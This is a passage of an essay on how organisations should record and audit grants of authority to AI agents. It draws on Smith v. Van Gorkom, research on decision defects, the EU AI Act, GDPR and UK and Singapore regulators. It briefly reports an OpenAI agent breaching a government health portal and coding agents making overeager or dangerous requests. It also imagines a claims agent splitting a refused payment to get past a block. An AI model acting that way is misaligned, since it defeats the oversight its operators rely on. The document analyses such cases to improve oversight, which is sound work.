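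The January minutes are the fullest in the case. They describe a discussion of the whole sequence of events "at great length", with lawyers present and each director polled. They also list the three choices the lawyers offered: recommend the sale, recommend against it, or stay neutral. The court held that a board still bound by the agreement couldn't legally choose either of the last two. The minutes helped the shareholders because they showed that the directors had misunderstood their options.

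In a footnote, the Delaware Supreme Court said the board would have been protected by "credible contemporary evidence demonstrating that the directors knew what they were doing". For record-keeping, the important word is "contemporary", because a file put together after a lawsuit begins has the same weakness as the Woods Files that the FBI rebuilt.

### What experience can replace

Two of the five judges dissented. Justice McNeilly wrote that the majority opinion read like "an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury". He thought the directors knew the company and business well enough to make an informed judgement on the spot. The five who were Trans Union employees had worked there for a combined 116 years. Four of the outside directors ran large companies, and one of them had been involved in more than 30 takeovers. The board had reviewed a five-year forecast in July, and in August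 a consultants' study that had taken 18 months to prepare.

He also pointed to the market. After the October meeting, an investment bank prepared a list of over 150 possible buyers, but none made a better offer that lasted. The investment firm KKR bid $60 but withdrew within hours.

The majority replied that nobody had mentioned the forecast or the consultants' study at the September meeting, and that neither was a valuation. It considered the market test almost meaningless under the terms Pritzker had obtained. General Electric's credit company was prepared to offer $2 to $5 a share more, but it needed more time, which Pritzker refused to give.

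The directors had also relied on the 48% premium Pritzker was paying over the last closing price. The majority answered that a premium can't show that a price is fair without other sound information about the company's value. The directors' argument has some force, because a buyer's willingness to pay that much more is some evidence that the price isn't terrible. But the majority has the better argument about experience. Experience helps a director know what to ask, but it couldn't tell the directors where the $55 price came from, which depended on what had happened over a few days in September. A claims manager with thirty years in insurance would also lack a necessary fact if nobody mentioned the trial.

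### Records written for a future lawsuit

Many lawyers thought the ruling would only produce more paperwork. Macey and Miller, in *Trans Union Reconsidered* (1988), argued that the facts didn't amount to even ordinary negligence, and that future boards could protect themselves by creating a record of careful deliberation. Boards would circulate documents in advance, keep minutes of a long discussion and buy a "fairness opinion", in which an investment bank states that a price is fair to shareholders. None of this guarantees a better deal. Directors may not read or understand the documents, and banks often give the opinion that management wants. In an earlier Delaware case, a bank brought its opinion to the directors' meeting with the price left blank.

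Macey and Miller thought the ruling's costs probably outweighed its benefits, but they saw one practical benefit. After the ruling, a board facing a three-day deadline could say it needed time for an outside opinion, without fearing liability if the bidder withdrew. An approver could use the same protection. If the insurer's rules make user 17 answerable for approving too quickly, user 17 has a reason to refuse a deadline set by the claims agent.

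The case settled for $23.5 million, more than twice the limit of the directors' insurance. The buyer paid most of it. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* reports that the cost of such insurance rose sharply, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature responded by allowing companies to put a clause in their charters that removes directors' liability for damages when they breach the duty of care. These clauses are now standard. Open Casebook describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay for carelessness, and calls it doubtful that they would do so on the same facts today.

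Companies kept producing the paperwork after the threat that prompted it had gone. Macey and Miller had predicted this, because a court can still block a careless deal and lawyers want to protect themselves against malpractice claims. A company that introduces authorisation records mainly to shield its approvers can expect the same result. AI agents make the problem worse, because a thick file in 1985 at least meant that somebody had spent money on it, whereas a claims agent can produce 200 pages of analysis and a polished set of reasons in minutes.

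An auditor can look for signs that the material affected the decision. The approver may have sent back a question, added a condition, granted $10,000 instead of $25,000, or refused a similar request with weaker evidence. Reasons that are worded almost identically in every file, or that were saved after the grant took effect, suggest that somebody wrote them for the auditor.

### Why conflicted decisions get stricter review

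The business judgment rule protects directors who are independent and have no personal stake in the decision. In other situations, courts apply stricter standards, as Ross Aronstam & Moritz's *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* explains. More information doesn't fix a conflict of interest, because a director who stands to gain may know every material fact and still choose the option that benefits them. That director may also decide which facts to gather. Under the strictest standard, entire fairness, the people defending the deal must show that both the process and the price were fair, so judges examine the decision itself as well as how the board reached it.

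The shareholders in the Trans Union case didn't allege self-dealing, so the court treated motive as irrelevant. An auditor might still have recorded that Van Gorkom owned 75,000 shares, worth about $4.1 million at $55 each, and was nearing retirement. He gained from a high price as a shareholder, but because he was about to leave, he may have preferred a quick sale to a better one a year later. Neither fact shows that he acted improperly, but the other directors could have taken both into account.

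Delaware has recently made conflicted deals easier to defend. According to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026), the In re Match Group ruling had worried companies by expanding entire-fairness review of deals with a controlling shareholder. In March 2025, the legislature created a "safe harbor", which Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* summarises as requiring approval by a special committee, by a majority of the other shareholders, or by both. Courts cannot award damages over a qualifying deal or grant other remedies, such as blocking it. In February 2026, the state's supreme court unanimously upheld the law in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy, including its application to earlier deals.

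Delaware's safe harbor amendments make the approvers' knowledge more important, because approval can prevent a court from ever examining the price. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance advises companies to obtain approval from an *informed* committee of disinterested directors, or from disinterested shareholders. The amendments aren't evidence that committees cure conflicts of interest. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that many people viewed the law as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of moving to other states.

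Suppose user 17's bonus depends on cutting claims-handling costs. The insurer should have someone whose pay doesn't depend on the new limit decide it, and should tell that person about the bonus, since user 17 probably chose some of the evidence. If user 17 has already decided, a complete file isn't enough, so the auditor should have someone independent judge whether $25,000 was a sensible limit.

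### Nineteen crises and seven defects

A court examines one decision after somebody complains about it, but researchers have also tried to find out whether careful procedures lead to better results across many decisions. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) studied how US presidents and their advisers handled 19 international crises after the Second World War. They used historical accounts to check the decision-making in each crisis for seven defects that Janis and Leon Mann had listed in the 1970s, then compared the number of defects with ratings of how the crisis turned out.

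The same list can be applied to Trans Union's September meeting, with the majority opinion as the only source:

| Defect | Trans Union's board |
|---|---|
| Overlooks alternatives | Considered one offer from one buyer |
| Overlooks objectives | Asked whether $55 was fair, not whether it was the best price obtainable |
| Ignores risks of the preferred choice | Asked nothing about shareholders' taxes |
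| Searches poorly for information | Requested no valuation and didn't ask to see Romans' study |
| Processes information selectively | Measured the offer against a share price that directors believed was too low |
| Doesn't reconsider rejected alternatives | No sign that it revisited a management buy-out, which Van Gorkom had vetoed two weeks earlier |
| Plans poorly for execution and setbacks | Didn't check that its two conditions were in the agreement |

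This gives the board seven defects out of seven. Scoring from Justice McNeilly's dissent would give a lower number, because he credits the directors with the forecast, the consultants' study and an active discussion that led to changes. Both opinions describe the same meeting, so the score depends partly on which account is used.

Herek and colleagues found that crises with more defects tended to end worse for US interests and to increase international conflict. Both correlations were about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. That is strong for this kind of research, but with only 19 crises the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The correlations also don't establish that the defects caused the bad outcomes, because a sudden, confusing crisis might cause both.

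### Welch's objection and the later studies

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best-documented crisis in the set. He argued that new evidence showed the sources behind its score were incomplete, and he questioned the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

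One disputed case could weaken the result of a study of 19 without refuting it. If a crisis with a very good outcome moved from one of the best process scores to one of the worst, a correlation of 0.6 would fall to roughly 0.4. Welch's objection is more serious for the other 18 crises, because if the sources were incomplete for the best-documented case, they were probably worse for the rest.

Incomplete sources alone could produce the correlation. A failed decision attracts inquiries, leaks and critical historians, which expose its defects, while accounts of a success come mostly from the participants' memoirs. Two equally careless groups would then receive different scores because one was lucky. Unlike historians, a company can avoid this by collecting the same record for every request before anyone knows the result.

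Later studies support the original finding but don't fully remove this doubt. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) identified five conditions that lead to such errors, including leaders with no tradition of impartiality and groups without methodical procedures. It reused the same 19 crises, so it isn't an independent test of the link between these errors and outcomes.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, provide a better test. They coded 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and surveyed 21 foreign policy experts about the outcomes. How a group was organised and how it processed information were both significantly related to outcomes. The situation it faced mattered very little, which counts against the idea that difficult crises explain both the poor procedures and the bad results. But the coders still worked from case studies written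 after the events. Schafer and Crichlow later extended the work to 39 cases in their book *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*.

These studies give the insurer a reason to record alternatives, objections and contingency plans as well as evidence. They don't justify setting a pass mark, because nobody has shown that a request with two defects is safe, and foreign policy crises are very different from insurance claims.

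### Testing what the approver understood

Courts and historians infer understanding from what people did, but medical researchers have tried to measure it directly. In *A Measure of Informed Choice*, Marteau, Dormandy and Michie (2001) developed a questionnaire for pregnant women offered screening for Down's syndrome. It tests what a woman knows about the screening and asks about her attitude to having it, and the researchers compare her answers with whether she had it. They count a choice as informed if she has good knowledge and acts in line with her attitude. Only two of the eight possible combinations of knowledge (good or poor), attitude (positive or negative) and action (accepting or declining) meet that definition.

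An approver decides for an organisation, so the insurer's written policy would have to take the place of personal values. Suppose the policy tolerates serious mistakes in at most 2% of claims. User 17 correctly answers that the agent made 12 serious mistakes in 40 claims, which is 30%, and raises the limit anyway. Under the medical measure, this isn't an informed choice, because it conflicts with the policy. A Delaware court might well call it informed, because user 17 knew the material facts, but would then have to ask whether user 17 had acted in good faith. An auditor should report separately that user 17 knew the facts and that the decision broke the policy.

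The main difficulty is when to ask the questions. If the auditor asks them six months later, the answers measure what user 17 remembers. If they appear on the approval screen before the decision, user 17 can copy the answers from the file without thinking about what they imply. The questions also show user 17 which facts matter, so the test may improve the decision it was meant to measure. The insurer would welcome that, but it makes the result a poor guide to how user 17 decides without a test.

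A harder exercise is to have the approver predict what an action will do before seeing the result. Before reading the agent's analysis, user 17 could estimate how many of last year's claims the agent would have paid on its own under a $25,000 limit, and their total value. In an invented example, user 17 estimates 300 claims worth $3 million, but the system applies the new limit to last year's files and finds 1,100 claims worth $12 million. User 17 learns, before granting the authority, that it is wider than they thought. A programmer could likewise predict which files a command will delete and compare the answer with a trial run on a copy.

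A copied answer is much less useful here, because the approver has to work out a consequence they haven't yet been shown. The record is also simple, with only the prediction, its time, the actual result and what the approver did next. But the exercise works only where somebody can compute the result. Nobody can work out from last year's files how fraudsters will behave once they learn that claims under $25,000 no longer reach a person. The exercise also takes time, so it suits standing rules and changes of role better than single commands.

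A wrong prediction isn't always the approver's fault. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can seem ineffective because the interface hid the evidence they needed to judge. If most approvers underestimate the same grant, the insurer should change the screen before it retrains the staff.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The Delaware court found that the directors had breached their duty because of how they decided. The shareholders didn't have to show that $55 was a grossly inadequate price, and in principle the board could have acted with gross negligence and still obtained a fair one. But the directors would owe damages only if a lower court found that the shares had been worth more than $55 on the day of the meeting.

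A well-informed decision can also turn out badly. Suppose good evidence indicates that the higher limit has a 95% chance of saving the insurer $400,000 and a 5% chance of losing it $2 million. The expected gain is $280,000, so an insurer that can afford the loss may reasonably accept. If the loss then occurs, the auditor will be under pressure to find a mistake.

Outcomes are some evidence of how carefully a decision was made. Suppose 5% of a careful approver's grants go wrong and 15% of a careless approver's do, and an auditor thinks user 17 is equally likely to be either. One bad outcome raises the probability that user 17 is careless from 50% to 75%, while one good outcome lowers it only to 47%. The auditor therefore has good reason to review user 17's file after a bad outcome, but almost no reason to skip the review after a good one.

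People find it hard to give an outcome so little weight. Baruch Fischhoff showed this hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975. Participants who had been told how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more predictable than participants who hadn't, even when asked to ignore what they knew. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) found a similar effect in judgements of negligence. About a quarter of the participants who were asked in advance said that a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. More than half of those who were told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution.

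The judges in the Trans Union case limited themselves to what the directors could have known on 20 September. But the judges had already read about KKR's $60 bid and General Electric's interest, and excluding evidence doesn't make people forget it.

Each way of judging a decision needs something different from the record and tends to go wrong in its own way:

| Method | What the record has to contain | Main error |
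|---|---|---|
| Delaware's legal test | What the approver received before deciding, and what else was within reach | Accepting reasons written afterwards or for show |
| Counting defects | Alternatives, searches and objections, recorded the same way for every decision | Hindsight |
| Knowledge and values | Answers given at the time, and the policy that the decision should fit | Measuring recall instead of judgement |
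| Prediction first | The prediction, saved before the result appears | Testing only effects that somebody can compute |

Seeded requests avoid hindsight because whoever writes them fixes the right answer in advance. For real requests, the best protection is to hide the outcome. The insurer could give an outside reviewer 20 old files, ten from grants that went badly and ten from grants that went well, each cut off at the minute of the decision. The reviewer would score all 20 before learning how any of them turned out. If the grants that went badly score clearly worse, the insurer has found faults in its process that it can fix. If the scores are similar, those grants may have been unlucky or the record may have left out whatever went wrong, and 20 files are too few to tell which.

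## European law and financial supervisors: what must be logged

The insurer can have a reviewer score 20 old files only if it has kept them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some companies to log what their AI systems do, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and recognising faces at a distance, and AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

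The Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the insurer's claims agent would probably fall outside them, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not settling household claims. A $25,000 limit probably wouldn't change that, but an agent that prices health cover would need the logs however little money it handled.

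### What Article 12 puts in the log

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most of these systems, the Act specifies the log's purposes but not its fields. The log must help people notice when the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification". It must also support monitoring by the provider, the company that develops the system, and by the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

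The closest Article 12 comes to an authority request is a substantial modification, which is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Letting a system set health premiums when it had previously only suggested them might count, but raising a spending limit might not, especially if the provider had planned for a range of limits. The provider must also describe its changes to the system in technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. But a deployer who widens an agent's limits on a settings page hasn't necessarily changed the provider's system, so the widest grant of authority an agent ever receives may not appear in either the Article 12 logs or the technical documentation.

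The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes comparing faces from camera footage with a database. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Set against the four things an auditor needs, the minimum looks like this:

| Content | Remote biometric identification | Other high-risk systems |
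|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The input data behind a match | Left open |
| Sources | The reference database | Left open |
| Conflicts | Left open | Left open |
| Review time | Left open; only the period of use | Left open |

Suppose a security team searches for the same suspect with three photographs. The first two searches find nothing, and the third returns a match. The failed searches are evidence against the match, but the minimum log keeps only the third photograph. An auditor could still spot the problem, because the log has to record the period of every use. If it showed three searches within ten minutes but only one photograph, the auditor would have good reason to ask about the other two.

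If the verifiers worked while the system was in use, the period of use can also show the longest their review could have taken, as the Utah timestamps do. If they compared the faces afterward, the log needs separate times for that.

### Two verifiers and one named bias

Article 14 requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify a biometric match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are probably the main users of such systems, so the exception could cover a large share of cases.

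A second verifier helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches (an invented rate). If their mistakes are unrelated, both confirm a false match in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the second always follows the first, the rate stays at 20%. Even two people who never speak to each other may be misled by the same blurred photograph, which would put the rate between 4% and 20%. Under the Act's introductory text, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough to record the separate verifications automatically in the log. For an auditor, that entry should show when each person answered and whether the second could see the first one's answer.

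For all high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty is misplaced, or at least should not fall on the provider alone. The design of the system can cause automation bias, but so can motivation and the way an organisation arranges its work, which the provider doesn't control. The insurer, for example, decides how many requests user 17 has to answer in a day. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

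Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone can enforce the awareness duty. To show that an overseer relied too much on a system, an authority has to know what the overseer should have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows that. Seeded requests partly solve this problem. A deployer could record its overseers' catch rates alongside their training certificates. The Act doesn't require this, but a certificate shows only that somebody told user 17 about automation bias, not that user 17 can resist it.

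### Six months is short for a grant

Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Financial institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the documents those rules already require.

Six months is a minimum, and for many decisions it would be too short. Nick van Terheyden, the Cigna patient whose vitamin D test a doctor refused to cover, won his case seven months after the test. When a grant sets a standing rule, its record also has to outlast the payments made under that rule, so the retention period should start when the grant ends. If user 17 raises the limit in January and the insurer deletes the file in July, nobody can check the authority for a payment in December.

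The words "under their control" create a practical gap because, with a hosted agent, the deployer may hold the approvals and the provider the rest. An auditor then has to obtain both logs and match them. OpenAI's compliance export, which lasts 30 days at most, would fall well short of six months if it were the only log of a high-risk system. A deployer should specify in its contract who keeps which records, and should copy the entries it will need.

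### Two standards for logging and oversight

Because Article 12 names few fields, technical standards will fill in much of the detail. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume the provider meets the matching requirement of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for such standards in 2023.

ISO and IEC released a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, for voting in 2025. Its public summary describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system. The summary doesn't mention an approver's reasons, contrary evidence or review time. prEN 18229-1 is the European draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, so it covers the subjects of both Article 12 and Article 14. As a draft, it gives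 a provider no legal presumption of conformity.

Standards bodies charge for the full texts, even though these rules determine what the public can later find out. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. That ruling should help anyone who wants to read the final European text without paying.

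Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias. This would keep the standards up to date but give an auditor little to check. Requiring a log of when each overseer opened the material and when they decided would be cruder but easier to enforce.

### Whether a person really decided

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. If the insurer handles the data of people in the EU, the GDPR covers it whether or not its agent is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a large claim would probably qualify as significant. The article makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

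Companies may be tempted to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also tell companies to record in their data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is, and at what stage. That assessment describes the process in general, so it wouldn't show what a particular reviewer did in a particular case.

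The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test in April 2023, in lawsuits brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said a specialised team of employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court didn't, because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. A 2024 directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human being to take any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. That makes it more likely that platform companies will have to prove what their reviewers did.

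Under the GDPR, a company must be able to demonstrate that it complied, so a thin record can count against it. Delaware's business judgment rule instead puts the burden of proof on whoever challenges the decision. If two managers left identical logs but only one had read the file, a Delaware court would start by presuming that both were informed, while a data protection court could find against the company in both cases. A company subject to the GDPR therefore has good reason to keep a record of what its reviewers asked, changed and refused.

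In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to the insurer's vendor if staff nearly always refuse claims with a high fraud score. To defend itself, the insurer would need to show how often staff departed from the score, and why.

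Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, takes a similar approach. If reviewers routinely agree with an AI system's output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. A very high approval rate, like the ones Anthropic reported for Claude Code's prompts, wouldn't prove this by itself, but it would make any evidence the company had kept of reviewers' assessments more important.

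Britain has since put the idea into law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. *UK financial services AI*, a vendor's guide (Braidwood, 2026), dates the new rules from 5 February 2026.

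*FCA AI strategy*, a set of notes for developers of lending agents, explains that a British company can now rely on its legitimate interests to make solely automated decisions, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. The company must inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and have a person intervene if they ask. It can therefore admit that no person made the decision, which seems better than having a doctor sign denials in batches, as happened at Cigna.

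### Singapore: a record before the action

On 3 July 2026, Singapore's financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a framework for AI agents with banks and technology companies, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the framework covers what an agent has authority to do, how to assess a proposed action before the agent carries it out, and which records to keep in case the result is not what anyone intended.

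Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR has institutions record the decision before the agent acts, for example before it makes a payment, places a trading order or approves credit. This prevents anyone from writing the justification after a payment has gone wrong. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* adds that the framework covers when to bring in a person.

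SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes SAFR's checks as designed to keep an agent's behaviour within mandates the institution has already defined. Those checks work well for deciding whether an $18,000 payment is within the claims agent's limit, but the institution still has to decide how to record a change to the limit itself.

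Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, asked a senior banker if a bank could adjust an agent's mandate immediately when circumstances shifted. Pan reports in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that the banker called this difficult and said it needed more analysis.

Raising an agent's limit can affect requests already waiting for review. Suppose the claims agent has a $5,000 limit and proposes an $18,000 payment at 14:00, so the request goes into the queue for a person to review. At 14:02 user 17 raises the limit to $25,000. If the software checks the queue again, the agent can now pay without anyone looking at the claim. The insurer may want that, or it may not have considered it. The record of a new mandate should therefore contain the old and new text, the minute the change took effect, and a rule for requests already in the queue.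 The record of each later payment should identify the version of the mandate that covered it.

Pan also argues that a bank should know what risk each human checkpoint reduces. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. His company sells software to firms that build agents, and one agent is a small basis for a general rule. Still, he sensibly proposes measuring where a person's intervention catches a material problem, changes an action or only adds delay. The insurer could do this by adding one field to record what the review changed.

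### Britain: existing duties and a new set of examples

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, states on its website, "We do not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI." On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its work with firms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the examples create no new requirements. They therefore don't require firms to record a change in an AI system's mandate.

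Several of the examples are still relevant to a request for more authority. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation and made the firms harder to audit. Others introduced governance only after deployment, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to challenge a decision. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) mentions firms that didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. The insurer could easily make the same mistake if it raised the limit but kept sampling the same number of small claims.

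The FCA also encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). If an inventory lists only current agents, an auditor could see from it only what the claims agent may do today. If the insurer saved a dated version each time somebody changed an entry, the inventory would also become a history of every grant of authority, with almost no extra work. British insurers already have a general duty to take reasonable care to keep adequate records of matters that regulatory rules cover, and it would be hard to argue that this duty doesn't extend to the limits on an agent that pays claims.

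The FCA's view of human review fits the evidence from Claude Code. Lewis Silkin report the FCA's warning that adding a person doesn't automatically reduce risk and can create a false sense of comfort. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that a firm which relies heavily on people to catch an AI system's mistakes should consider changing the system or how the firm uses it. If the firm logged what reviewers corrected, it would see where to start making those changes.

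Refusals may soon matter to the regulator too. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA will extend its existing rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. If the insurer's system stopped the claims agent from splitting a refused payment into smaller ones, that might count as a near miss. The insurer could recognise it as one only if the log linked the attempts to the refusal.

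In November the FCA turned to customers' own agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A bank that records these details when it receives an instruction becomes a second writer of the kind Zhao wanted. The bank also needs to know when a customer narrows the agent's authority, or it may go on accepting payments under an expired consent.

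The regulator plans to work with industry and AI companies to develop a framework for agentic finance, covering agent identity, delegated authority, execution and accountability. There is some time to develop it. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but Legal 500 reports that these agents mostly supported decisions that people made and carried out. The results may not apply to firms that didn't take part.

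### Keeping enough without keeping everything

Records an auditor would like to keep may be a problem under data protection law. The GDPR lets a company hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and requires the company to delete or anonymise the data once that purpose is served. Logging rules and the GDPR conflict most clearly in the biometric log. If the system wrongly matches Weber with a suspect, the mistake puts his photograph in the log, and the deployer has to keep it for months. An auditor needs the photograph to establish that the match was wrong, but Weber would probably want it deleted.

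The AI Act's six-month minimum gives way where data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure gives way where a company needs data to meet a legal obligation or to handle legal claims. Neither rule lets a company keep everything in case it turns out to be useful. The insurer therefore needs a reason for each kind of record, and the reasons lead to different periods. The ones below are suggestions, not legal minimums:

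| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each grant, its reasons and the list of evidence | Six years after the grant ends | Customers may dispute a payment long after the decision |
| Claims files used as evidence | As long as the grant's record, with names replaced by codes | An auditor has to be able to recompute the error rate |
| Full transcripts of the agent's work | One year | They contain the most personal data, but problems can take months to surface |
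| User 17's activity on screen | Until the yearly audit, then only the list of documents opened and the review interval | The detail is intrusive and soon loses its value |

If there is an incident, complaint or lawsuit, the organisation should stop deleting any records connected with it. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should be able to order this, because that team may prefer to let the records expire.

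Much of the data in an authorisation record also duplicates data held elsewhere. If user 17 approves a limit based on 400 claims, the insurer can freeze the version of each customer file in the claims system and store a reference and a hash in the record, instead of copying all 400 files. Customer data then stays in one place under one set of access rules. This works only if the claims system preserves old versions, which the insurer should test by retrieving a few.

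Trade secrecy is another objection, usually raised about sources. The vendor of the fraud score that user 17 relied on may refuse to explain how it works. Uber made a similar argument, but the Amsterdam court found that its interest in secrecy didn't justify leaving drivers without an explanation of automated decisions against them. The Court of Justice suggested a procedure in February 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

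The AI Act works similarly. Authorities can demand a provider's logs but must keep them confidential. A person affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The insurer could copy this arrangement in its contract with the vendor. User 17's file would contain the score, the model version and the model's measured error rate on the insurer's own claims, which reveal little about the method. The vendor would deposit the method with an outside auditor, who could examine it if a dispute depended on how the score was calculated. If a vendor refuses even to let the insurer measure the error rate, user 17 cannot judge how reliable the score is, and the file should record the refusal as evidence against the request.

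## What the cases share, and one record filled in and audited

A record that a company keeps for six years can still lack what an auditor needs. The table compares the records left by the eight cases, and its fifth column covers evidence, sources, conflicts and review time.

| Case | Who asks | Who decides | Who writes the record | Which of the four it holds | What a check found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
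| Codex | The coding agent | The user or a reviewing model | Codex | Evidence and sources; review time only for the model | The model caught 90.3% of overeager test requests |
| Claude Code | The coding agent | The user or a classifier | Claude Code | Evidence and waiting time, both optional | Testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Document agent | The agent | A signed-in employee | The agent, a permission server and a mail gateway | None | One email had no grant |
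| Medicare portal | Nobody | Nobody | OpenAI, in activity logs | None | OpenAI had documented the breach by day 54 |
| FBI applications | A case agent | A judge | The FBI | Evidence and sources | 209 errors in 29 applications |
| Utah warrants | A police officer | A judge | The officer and the e-Warrants software | Evidence and review time | Half of approvals took under three minutes |
| Cigna denials | Software | A doctor | Cigna | Review time, as an average | 1.2 seconds per claim |
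| Trans Union | The chief executive | The board | The company | Almost nothing from the September meeting | The court ruled the decision uninformed |

None of these records had a dependable place to note contrary facts or personal stakes. Congress has since required FBI applications to include one for contrary facts.

### What went wrong more than once

In six of the eight cases, the people who wanted approval also supplied the material for the decision. The missing contrary facts were usually readily available. The FBI had already interviewed Steele's source, and Trans Union's chief financial officer was in the boardroom. Anthropic had published its 17% miss rate on real cases five months before the article that left it out. Someone outside the requesting team would probably have found all three with a few hours to search the organisation's files and question its staff.

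People who get too many approval requests often answer them too quickly, and they also arrange to receive fewer. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point skipped permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Each of those choices replaced many small decisions with one large decision that took about a second.

Few of the cases had a second writer. Utah's e-Warrants software is the best real example, since it records the timestamps itself instead of relying on the judge to report them. The Medicare portal had nothing that worked as well. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes no explanation for this, but reports that the Prime Minister wanted the investigation to cover why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

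The pattern extends beyond these cases. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 gave a clear account of how the system monitors and traces actions, but only 6 gave one of where someone can stop an action, 4 of independent checking, and 2 of recovery from mistakes. These numbers don't measure how common the controls are, because companies may have controls they don't publish and the researchers deliberately chose detailed documents. A survey that Surapani and colleagues cite found a similar gap, with only 28% of organisations able to trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

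### Why one form won't suit every request

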